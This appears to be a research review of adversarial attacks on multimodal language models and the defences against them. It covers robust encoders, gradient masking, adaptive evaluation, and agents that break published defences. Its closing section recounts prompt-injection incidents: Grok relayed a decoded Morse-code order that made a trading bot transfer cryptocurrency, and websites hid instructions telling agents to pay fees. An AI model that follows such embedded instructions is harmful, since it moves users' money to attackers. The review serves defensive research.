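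### Keeping the embedding in place

Adversarial training of a complete multimodal language model is expensive, so most researchers have worked on the encoder alone. The best-known result is FARE, a robust version of CLIP that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, write its objective as

$$\min_{\omega} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| g_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i) - g_\omega(x_i + \delta_i) \big\|^2$$

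where $g_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original encoder and $g_\omega$ is a copy in training. For each image $x_i$, the attack looks for the change that moves the copy's embedding furthest from the original embedding of the unaltered image. Training then adjusts the copy to bring the embedding back. The method needs no labels or captions, and it directly opposes embedding attacks.

A developer can swap the copy into a model like LLaVA without retraining the language model, because the copy's embeddings stay close to the original ones. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to match attacked images with short captions such as "a photo of a dog". It made CLIP more robust as a classifier but damaged LLaVA's answers more than the copy does, because its training didn't keep the embeddings close to the original ones.

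Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied the same idea to CLIP's text encoder. This raised its accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character in an article. The training helps search engines and image generators that use this encoder, but not LLaVA, which uses only CLIP's image encoder.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how FARE affects LLaVA's accuracy. With a budget of 2/255, attacks reduced accuracy on questions about images from 55.3% to 2.5% with the original CLIP, but only from 48.1% to 29.0% with FARE. On unaltered images, FARE reduced accuracy most for questions that require reading text in a picture, from 45.3% to 26.4%. Reading small lettering depends on fine detail, some of which the encoder probably learns to ignore during robust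 training.

The researchers' own method, DAFT, also pulls the embedding of an attacked image towards the embedding of its caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. It raised accuracy under attack from 29.0% to 30.1% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 48.1% to 47.5%. The choice of wrong caption had a much larger effect. Using the least similar caption instead reduced average accuracy under attack in image classification from 38.9% to 0.2%, because the encoder could already tell such captions from the correct one and had almost nothing left to learn.

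In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) finetuned CLIP the way OpenAI originally trained it. They collected a million captioned pictures from the web, attacked the pictures and trained the encoder to match each one with its own caption among the others in the batch. Over 14 image datasets, this method, AdvFLYP, had an average accuracy of 38.4% under attacks of up to 1/255, compared with 22.1% for FARE. On unaltered images, AdvFLYP lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 55.8%, while FARE lowered it to 59.5%.

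AdvFLYP's robustness falls quickly as the changes get larger. Its average accuracy was 21.7% at 2/255 and about 6% at 4/255. The drop isn't surprising, since Xing and colleagues trained it only against changes of 1/255, but attackers have no reason to stay within that limit.

### Encoders that learn under attack from the start

All of these methods repair an encoder that has already learned to rely on fragile patterns. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue that staying close to CLIP's embeddings limits how robust an encoder can become. They built versions of LLaVA with different encoders, including some that other researchers had trained from the beginning on attacked images and captions from the web. They then attacked each version with full access to its weights.

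The table shows averages for unaltered images and for the strongest attack at 8/255. The caption score measures how closely a description matches descriptions written by people.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Caption score, unaltered | Caption score, attacked | Correct answers, unaltered | Correct answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
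| Adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Trained under attack on web images and captions, then on ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| Trained under attack on web images and captions only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The encoder in the last row is the same size as CLIP's and did better than FARE both with and without an attack. Further training on ImageNet seems to have made encoders less useful for a language model, since the encoder in the fourth row is larger but did worse on every measure.

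Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial training on images with captions matters most, and that scale without captions isn't enough. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, but the second is less certain because the only encoder in the table trained without captions was also small and had much less training data. A fair test would need an encoder adversarially trained on as many web images, but without their captions.

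Before building the full models, the researchers ran a less compute-intensive test to predict which encoders would work. They fitted a single matrix to convert each encoder's embeddings into CLIP's, then attacked the combination as an image classifier. The encoders trained on web images and captions also did best in this test, so developers may be able to rule out poor candidates without training a language model around each one.

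Adversarial training of the language model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With the best encoder from the table, it raised accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 51.9% to 49.4%. With the original CLIP, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 54.5% to 36.5% and left accuracy under attack at zero. The language model can't recover information that the encoder has lost, so it may have learned to rely less on images.

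When Malik and colleagues let the robust encoder's weights change during this training, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. A developer who trains a robust encoder further with the rest of the model could therefore lose much of the protection without noticing, unless they test for it.

Robust encoders also resisted attacks that tried to make LLaVA write a particular caption. These attacks succeeded almost every time with the original CLIP and mostly succeeded with FARE at 8/255, but they rarely succeeded with the encoders trained under attack from the start. The researchers tested only 25 pictures with three target captions each, though they ran each attack for 10,000 steps. With the robust encoders, LLaVA also produced less toxic text in response to jailbreak images, although none of the training had dealt with jailbreaks.

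These results are the best evidence that robustness can carry over from classifiers to multimodal language models. But a model that answers 30% of questions correctly under attack is still far from secure. The main tests also allowed changes of at most 8/255, half the limit that researchers typically use against commercial models, and used only small open models. It isn't publicly known whether any commercial developer trains its encoders this way.

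### Robust to attacks, worse on unusual photographs

Adversarial training prepares a model for one kind of difficulty, small changes to an image's pixels. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on images without such changes. Some showed objects with misleading labels stuck to them. Others came from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 ordinary photographs that people recognise about 90% of the time but that a standard classifier got wrong. A third set came from an image generator given prompts chosen to produce confusing scenes, such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day.

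Robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of these tests. On average, they recognised 34% of the ImageNet-A photographs and 32% of the objects with misleading labels. SigLIP 2, a newer encoder without adversarial training, did best overall.

The comparison has weaknesses. Two of the six robust models were trained with TeCoA, which was already known to generalise poorly, and the averages combine models of different sizes. Jia and colleagues also tested encoders with small task-specific components added, so complete multimodal language models might behave differently.

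However, Xing and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the same encoder before and after adversarial training. On unaltered ImageNet-A photographs, accuracy fell from 29.7% with the original CLIP to 13.3% with AdvFLYP. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, it fell from 33.3% to 22.4%. On the 14 more ordinary collections, accuracy fell by an average of only about six percentage points.

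The linear example suggests why. When the obvious pattern is missing, as in a photograph of an object from an odd angle, a classifier has to rely on weaker clues, and adversarial training removes many of those. The robust encoders in Malik and colleagues' study may have less of this problem, since they lost little accuracy on ordinary images, but they weren't part of the audit. For a model that describes photographs from a car or a hospital, unusual scenes may be far more common than attacks, so a developer has to test the system on both before deciding whether a robust encoder makes it safer.

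### Whether more reasoning helps

Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much effort the model spends on it. If more reasoning made models harder to fool, developers could improve security without retraining them.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers gave the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more time to think while attacking them in several ways, mostly through text. More reasoning generally made the attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, although the models had received no adversarial training for these tasks. There were important exceptions, including attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

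Nie and colleagues found no such benefit against their embedding attack, O-Attack. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high, and the attack's success rate didn't fall consistently on either model. On GPT-5.5, it rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort. In one case, the model described the picture correctly when it answered directly but described the attacker's target after reasoning at length.

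The rise from 64% to 70% is weak evidence that reasoning makes the problem worse. If the test used 100 images per setting, as the round percentages suggest, a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. But the results count against reasoning as a reliable defence, because a strong effect like the one OpenAI reported for text would have been visible even in a small sample.

The two studies probably disagree because they involve different kinds of attack. When a message contains a suspicious instruction, the model can compare it with the user's request and its own rules, and ignore it. More time helps because the model has all the information it needs to make that comparison. An embedding attack changes the evidence before the reasoning starts. If the encoder's vectors describe sheep in a field, the model will describe sheep even if it reasons carefully.

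If this explanation is right, more reasoning should help against instructions written inside images, because the model can read them correctly and only has to recognise that they don't come from the user. It might also help when an embedding attack only partly succeeds, because the model could recognise an odd mixture, such as sheep in the cabin of a speedboat, as a sign of tampering. Some models can also get new views of a picture by cropping or enlarging it while they reason, but this may not help much because the changes made by O-Attack and similar methods are already designed to survive cropping.

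## How defences are tested, and what their record shows

Adversarial training is one of the few defences for image classifiers that still work after other researchers have tried to break them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that failed when retested. Many had looked strong in their developers' own tests, often because the attacks in those tests had failed for reasons unrelated to security. The same can happen with defences for multimodal language models.

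### How a defence can hide a weakness

Projected gradient descent needs a gradient to determine which way to change each pixel. Some defences remove or scramble the gradient without making the model's answers any more stable, which researchers call gradient masking.

Take a linear classifier whose score $s$ is the logarithm of the odds that it gives the right class. For one image the score is 4, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower it by 4.7, as in the earlier calculation. The score drops to −0.7 and the classifier gets the image wrong. Now suppose the developer multiplies every score by $k = 100$. Positive scores stay positive and negative ones stay negative, so every possible image gets the same label as before, including the adversarial ones. But the loss and its slope are

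$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-ks}\right), \qquad \frac{dL}{ds} = -\frac{k}{1 + e^{ks}}$$

With $k = 1$ the slope is about −0.018, which is enough for an attack that only uses its sign. With $k = 100$ the slope is about $-2 \times 10^{-172}$. The 32-bit numbers common in neural network software can't represent nonzero magnitudes below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the slope to zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged. Starting from a random nearby image doesn't help, because random noise hardly moves the score. A tester would report that the attack never succeeds. If the tester makes the attack lower the score directly instead of raising the loss, it works on every image it worked on before.

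The neural networks that at first seemed to resist Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors had a similar flat region by accident. Rounding also masks gradients, because a rounded value stays the same when the input changes slightly. Randomness masks them too, because it makes the gradient point in a different direction each time it is computed.

Attackers can get around this in several ways. They can prepare the image on an undefended copy of the model and rely on it to fool the defended one too, or use an attack that needs only the model's answers. If a defence includes a step that barely changes its input, such as a filter that removes noise, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues suggest running the step normally but computing the gradient as if the step did nothing. Some multimodal models turn images into codes, which involves rounding, so the failure of an ordinary gradient attack on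 such a model is only weak evidence of robustness.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A model's true robust accuracy $R$ is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every allowed change. A tester can only try some of those changes. If an attack picks the change $a(x)$ for image $x$, then

$$R = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big] \;\le\; \Pr\big[f(x+a(x)) = y\big]$$

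The test measures the right-hand side, so it gives an upper bound on robustness. A better attack can only lower that bound. (A certificate from randomised smoothing gives a lower bound instead.)

When testers use several attacks, they should combine the results image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 images, and 10 images fool it under both attacks. Together the attacks succeed on 70 images, so robust accuracy is at most 30%, although testing with either attack alone would give 60%.

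The bound can be very loose. Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA fitted with the robust encoder FARE at a budget of 8/255. The model answered 25.9% of questions correctly under a single attack, but only 14.2% under a stronger series of attacks, which used several correct answers for each question and attacked the surviving images again with more precise arithmetic. They also re-tested a defence from an earlier study that requires only a warning in the prompt that someone might have altered the image. The warning had seemed to help against a single attack, but it hardly helped LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder against the stronger series.

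Random testing is weaker still, because it is likely to miss rare failures that an attacker would search for deliberately. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### What an adaptive evaluation requires

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that evaluating a defence without such attacks is of very little use. Even when attackers don't have the weights, testers should assume the attackers know how the defence works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, and they follow it by publishing their algorithms and keeping only the keys secret.

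A defence may keep some information secret if the developer can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. For example, a defence may use fresh random noise for every image, as long as the attacker knows what kind of noise it is. It may not rely on adding a fixed secret vector to the model's output, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

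The tester then has to take the attacker's role and work out why existing attacks might fail against this particular defence. Running standard attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defences. The attack also has to stay within the limits stated in the defence's robustness claim. Showing that larger changes break the defence may be useful, but it doesn't refute that claim.

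If the attack still fails, a few checks can show whether the attack itself is at fault:

- Doubling the number of steps shouldn't make the attack noticeably more successful. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
- A larger budget should make it more successful. At half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.
- An attack that uses gradients should beat one that only sees the model's answers. If it doesn't, the defence is probably masking gradients.
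- If the defence is random, the attack should succeed once the tester fixes the randomness to a single value.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence can pass all such checks. Re-testing defences is also slow. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested a group of defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. In 2019, about ten papers proposed a new defence for every one that re-tested earlier defences.

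### More than thirty broken defences

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner broke ten methods for detecting adversarial images. A 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made gradient masking widely known. Carlini, Rando and colleagues say the study broke eight defences, but according to its own summary, it fully broke six of nine defences from a single conference and partly broke a seventh.

After that, more developers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but defences still failed. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen that, according to the prompt injection benchmark *AutoDojo* (2026), had all gone through adaptive evaluation. Croce and colleagues broke another nine in 2022. The developers' adaptive attacks had been too weak, perhaps because it is hard to try seriously to break one's own work.

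Nicholas Carlini gave an extreme example in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A paper at a leading computer security conference presented a defence whose classifier labelled 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. When Carlini ran the developers' own attack on some of the photographs, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

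### From 62% to 11%

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024, looked more convincing. It makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise to them and classifies them using several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax then adjusts the layers' scores and takes the third-highest score for each class, so that one or two fooled layers can't decide the answer. The paper reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also reported that optimising a blank image until the network classified it as a cat produced cat-like features. Researchers had seen this before in networks that really were robust, and it suggested that the gradients were useful.

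Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the developers' public code. Their figures were somewhat lower than those in the original paper, which used larger models and longer training. They then strengthened the attack step by step, keeping the perturbation budget at 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
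|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, prepared on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while preparing the attack. Images prepared this way fooled the real defence more often than images prepared on the real defence, so CrossMax had been masking gradients. A fall of 50 percentage points is far too large to be chance, even though the test used only 100 images from each collection.

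Every technique in the attack already existed, and two existing checks would have exposed the problem. The first plots how the loss changes around an image, which in this case showed a surface full of spikes. The second retrains the last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then counts how often the attack being tested finds it. The original attack found it only 60% of the time.

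The first version of this re-test was wrong too. Its attack ran in stages, and each stage applied the limit on changes relative to the previous stage's result instead of the original image, so some changes were up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program, which is a sensible precaution for anyone reporting a high attack success rate.

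### Can AI agents do the testing?

A re-test takes an expert days or weeks, so most defences never get one. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents could do this re-testing. The agent receives the paper and code for an image defence and has to produce altered images that defeat it. Scoring only requires running the defended classifier on those images.

*AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, collects 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 tidy versions that Google wrote for a self-study course. In the first results, from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but 13% of the real defences, and the best agent on the real defences broke 21%. In the version published later that year, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course versions.

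Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from messy research code rather than the attacks themselves. The real defences also separate the models better, since Opus 4, at 79%, was hardly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the course versions. These scores are from 2025 models, so today's agents can probably break more defences. A successful attack on the benchmark doesn't settle whether a defence works, because the researchers may have run some defences with poor settings.

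Agents have also begun to attack language models. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that designed new white-box attacks by repeated trial and error, and these attacks beat all of the more than 30 existing methods it compared them with. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three recent defences against prompt injection and wrote attacks tailored to them, raising attack success rates by up to 50% to 60%. Human researchers had already found the same weakness on a larger scale. *AutoDojo* reports that when Nasr and colleagues re-tested published language-model defences against very strong attackers, success rates against many of them rose back above 90%.

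### Does random noise protect multimodal models?

In June 2026 Malik and colleagues reported on a very simple defence for LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. The defence adds random noise to each image before the model receives it. Under strong attacks, it raised the model's performance from almost nothing to about the level of models with robust encoders, and it reduced performance only slightly on unaltered images.

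In the basic version of the test, the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know that the defence adds noise. Malik and colleagues call this a black-box setting, although the term usually means that the attacker lacks the weights. Kerckhoffs' principle assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, so a defence's success in this setting is weak evidence of security. The important question is whether the attack averaged over the noise.

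Averaging matters because each random draw gives a different gradient. Suppose the average slope for one pixel over all possible noise is 1, but the slope for a single noisy copy has a standard deviation of 5. An attacker who uses one copy gets the direction right 58% of the time. Averaging over 10 copies raises this to 74%, and over 100 copies to 98%.

Malik and colleagues did run a test of this kind. Their attack averaged the loss over several noisy copies, with noise levels that covered the defence's range, and the defence's noise still helped substantially. This is better evidence than many earlier defences had, but its strength depends on the number of copies, which the paper describes only as "multiple". Zhang and colleagues found it crucial to average over enough random draws when attacking Ensemble Everything Everywhere, and their attack improved consistently up to about 100 draws.

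Malik and colleagues also say that noise does not help against fully adaptive attackers with white-box access. They recommend it only as a practical obstacle for attackers who know less. The results support this limited use, but they don't show that noise would protect a product once attackers had studied it.

Their explanation of why noise works is that adversarial changes push an image's features into an unstable region, and noise pushes them partly back. With CLIP, the cosine similarity between the features of an attacked image and those of the original rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as the noise increased. With their robust encoder, it was about 0.95 at every noise level. The explanation also suggests that an attacker might get around the defence by averaging over noise to find changes that don't have this instability. Images altered to survive random cropping already fool commercial models,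 so making ones that survive random noise may not be much harder.

A more convincing test would increase the number of noisy copies until the attack stopped improving. It would also attack the encoder alone, by shifting the image's embedding, because averaging over hundreds of copies is feasible when the language model is left out. There is some reason to expect that the defence would fail, since Zhang and colleagues list random changes to the input among the ideas that had already failed for image classifiers.

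### The argument from history

Carlini's talk and the position paper by Rando and colleagues use this record to predict what will happen with language models. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Making an image classifier resist small changes is a precisely defined problem, and it is easy to test a proposed solution.
2. Researchers wrote about 9,000 papers on it in ten years and made little progress.
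3. Making a language model safe is a vaguer problem, and it is harder to test a proposed solution.
4. A vaguer problem that is harder to test will probably take longer to solve.

They conclude that progress in defending language models is likely to be slow and that people should distrust defences that haven't survived a serious attack. The record of broken defences is enough to justify that distrust. The forecast of slow progress depends on all four steps of the argument, most of which are open to dispute.

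Carlini says testing is easy because the gradient descent that trains a network can also attack it. Ordinary software has no similar method, so people have to look for bugs one by one. Carlini claims to be able to tell within two days whether an image defence works. Yet developers misjudged more than thirty of their own defences, so testing was easy mainly for a few specialists. Researchers who misjudged defences they could check automatically will probably also misjudge ones they can't.

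Whether this counts as "little progress" is partly a matter of perspective. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46% for Mądry and colleagues' network in 2017 to about 75% in 2024, closing two thirds of the gap to the estimated human level of 90%. Carlini argues that steady gains up to 2020 had made 90% look reachable by now, but accuracy then levelled off. The number of papers probably overstates the effort. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with 1,652 papers that seemed to propose defences. They found 211 that clearly did, differed enough from each other and came with code, but they could get only 46 of those to run.

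Carlini concedes that researchers may have chosen too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who knows every weight and can change any pixel in any way within the budget. If so, the lack of progress is weaker evidence about whether a commercial service that keeps its weights secret can be protected. But secrecy hasn't protected such services from embedding attacks such as O-Attack, though that attack used twice the usual budget. Jailbreaks are harder to defend against in one respect, because the attacker has no limit on changes. Carlini advises choosing safety goals that don't require solving adversarial examples first. For example, a payment agent could require the user's approval for every transfer, so that misreading an image is less likely to cost anyone money.

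Rando and colleagues argue convincingly that language-model defences are harder to test. Harmful text has no mathematical definition, so researchers usually use another language model to judge it. A defence that filters replies with a similar model can then get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful replies. Even people often can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

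Some of this applies less to attacks through images, where gradient attacks work well and the goal can be precise, such as making the model write one particular sentence. Testing the image input of an open multimodal model is therefore more like testing a classifier than testing a chatbot. AI agents may also make text attacks easier to automate, although Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found stronger attacks than existing automated methods did.

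Some of the vagueness may also be a choice. Rando and colleagues discuss the objection that researchers could have chosen simple problems for language models, such as preventing jailbreaks that add only a fixed number of words, but preferred to take on real attackers. Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2025 that work on language models risked repeating the mistakes made with images. They treat slow progress as avoidable, and called for simpler, reproducible and more measurable objectives. Rando and colleagues mostly agree, since they recommend well-defined subproblems for research that aims at scientific understanding. For example, researchers could give a multimodal agent images altered within a fixed limit and count how often it uses a forbidden tool. This test would cover only a small part of safety, but different laboratories could compare their results.

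The most practical objection is that a company can defend a running service in ways that aren't possible for a published classifier. It can watch for repeated attempts, block accounts, add filters and retrain the model after an attack. Rando and colleagues accept that layered defences have clearly helped to protect users. But they worry that complicated and secret systems are harder for outsiders to test, and that doing better against typical attacks is weak evidence of how a system will do against the strongest ones. GPT-5.4, for example, looked fairly safe against M-Attack but not against O-Attack. Monitoring also has less to detect when an attacker prepares an image entirely on open models and uploads it once. A company also can't patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

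Adding a layer of defence helps only if that layer can stop an attack by itself. Malik and colleagues built a version of LLaVA with two encoders, a robust one and the ordinary CLIP encoder. On one collection of photographs, the caption score under attack at 8/255 was 75.6 with the robust encoder alone and 10.9 with both, because the second encoder gave the attacker another way to reach the language model. A separate filter that can reject the final answer is instead an additional barrier to the attack.

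## From attack results to an estimate of risk

A vulnerability is a way to make a system fail, such as an altered photograph of a motorboat that a model describes as sheep. It is exploitable if a real attacker could find and use it with the access, skill and money they have. Risk also depends on how often attackers would try and how much harm they would do. O-Attack's 77.2% success rate on GPT-5.4 shows that the model is vulnerable, and it is some evidence of exploitability because the attack needed only public encoders. But a company that uses the model to caption photographs can't estimate its expected losses from the success rate alone.

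Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. Laboratory tests instead mostly measure the chance that an attack works once somebody tries it.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that people who attack machine-learning systems use simple tactics, which is why companies haven't made researchers' defences a priority. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also got data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000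 phishing pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

This sample could easily have missed a gradient attack. It contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, whereas Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors was designed to get a confident verdict of "harmless". The researchers also concede in their slides that they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

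Simple tactics often take less effort, even when a clever attack would work. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Most research counts queries but not the expert's time, which may be the largest cost. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted labour.

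Raff and colleagues reviewed eight well-known "real-world" cases and found that many were academic tests or weaknesses reported to the company. In one of the real crimes, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government tax system's facial recognition check, and obtained 77 million dollars with false invoices. The system was supposed to accept the faces they showed it, so they didn't need to alter a photograph invisibly. Raff and colleagues suggest that in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have been a better check than a face.

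The evidence from computer security is similar. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could also try random changes to a file and keep whichever works best.

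Researchers also tend to assume more access than attackers have. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. The conditions for a white-box attack with altered inputs existed in 4.1% of cases, and those for a black-box attack in 34.6%. About 16% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the black-box attacks in the paper's comparison needed.

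These figures are a poor guide to multimodal language models because Grosse and colleagues ran the survey in 2023 and left out people who worked only with services like ChatGPT. The researchers also warn that the real threat may be larger than practitioners know.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one that is less accurate. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

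$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = (1-A+z)\big(c_n(1-p) + c_a p\big)$$

The formula assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on others. If both kinds of error cost the same, it reduces to $z = Ap$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Most robust models lose more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building one.

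The advice changes if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary error. If it does 100 times as much, the robust model in this example could lose up to 48 percentage points of accuracy and still be worth using.

Real robust models also let many attacks through. In Malik and colleagues' tests of LLaVA, the best robust encoder of CLIP's size prevented only 25.9 errors per 100 questions about attacked images, and caused 2.6 extra errors per 100 questions about unaltered ones. If all errors cost the same, it pays off once attacks make up about 9% of inputs:

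$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{2.6}{25.9} \approx 0.10$$

If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, one attacked image in 1,000 is enough.

Raff and colleagues recommend work on robust models for governments, banks, and companies whose models are built into other people's products. They also expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way into a company that improves only its ordinary security.

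### Why the past may be a poor guide

In 2023, Raff and colleagues called white-box attacks impractical because an attacker would have to break in and steal the model. But an attacker can simply download a public encoder. Grosse and colleagues' 4.1% figure covers only systems whose own model was accessible to outsiders, but 48.1% of respondents said they start from someone else's model and train it further. An attacker might have a close surrogate for some of the resulting models.

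The computing cost is also small. O-Attack takes about four minutes per image on a consumer graphics card. If such a card rents for 50 cents an hour, an image costs about 3 cents. An attacker who gains $G$ from each success, succeeds with probability $q$ and pays $c$ per attempt makes a profit when

$$qG > c$$

If a successful attack is worth 5 dollars to the attacker, a success rate of 0.7% is enough to cover the cost of computing. This estimate leaves out the labour of setting up the attack, but AI agents can now do part of that work. They have broken many published image defences and designed new attacks on language models.

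Agents also increase what an attacker can gain. An attacker rarely profits when a classifier mislabels a picture, but an agent with access to a wallet can send the attacker money. In April 2026, Google predicted that prompt injections would become more numerous and more sophisticated because AI systems have become more valuable targets and automation has made attacks cheaper.

The argument is stronger for written instructions than for calculated pixel changes. A hidden sentence costs almost nothing, works on many models and requires no surrogate. Attackers have little reason to spend even 3 cents on pixel changes while hidden sentences work. They may switch if filters become good at detecting suspicious text, or if they need a model to misread a picture, for example to evade a content filter.

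### Incidents and demonstrations

Attackers have already stolen money through prompt injection. In May 2026 someone posted a message in Morse code on X and got Grok, the platform's chatbot, to decode it. Grok's public reply contained an order to transfer cryptocurrency, addressed to a trading bot run by the company Bankr. The bot treated the reply as a command and sent 3 billion tokens, worth about $200,000, from a wallet that Bankr had automatically created for Grok's account.

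The wallet could make such transfers because it held a membership token. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that the attacker sent the token to the wallet, while The Insider's Russian-language *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports that the attacker found the token already there. According to a Bankr developer, 80% of the money was returned.

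Later that month Bankr lost at least $170,000 from 14 more wallets, according to The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks*. The company promised to compensate users in full. The cause is less certain, because the security researcher who blamed another exchange between Grok and the bot was quoting the bot's own explanation.

Other attacks were live but may not have earned the attackers anything. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes websites that impersonate legitimate services. One offered a fake programming library and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a licence fee. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the attacker's wallet had received payments, but none for the amount requested. In an isolated demonstration, Zscaler gave an agent a payment tool, and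 four of the 26 language models tested paid.

*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed reviewer. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days. Those were also demonstrations, which show what is possible but not how often criminals do it.

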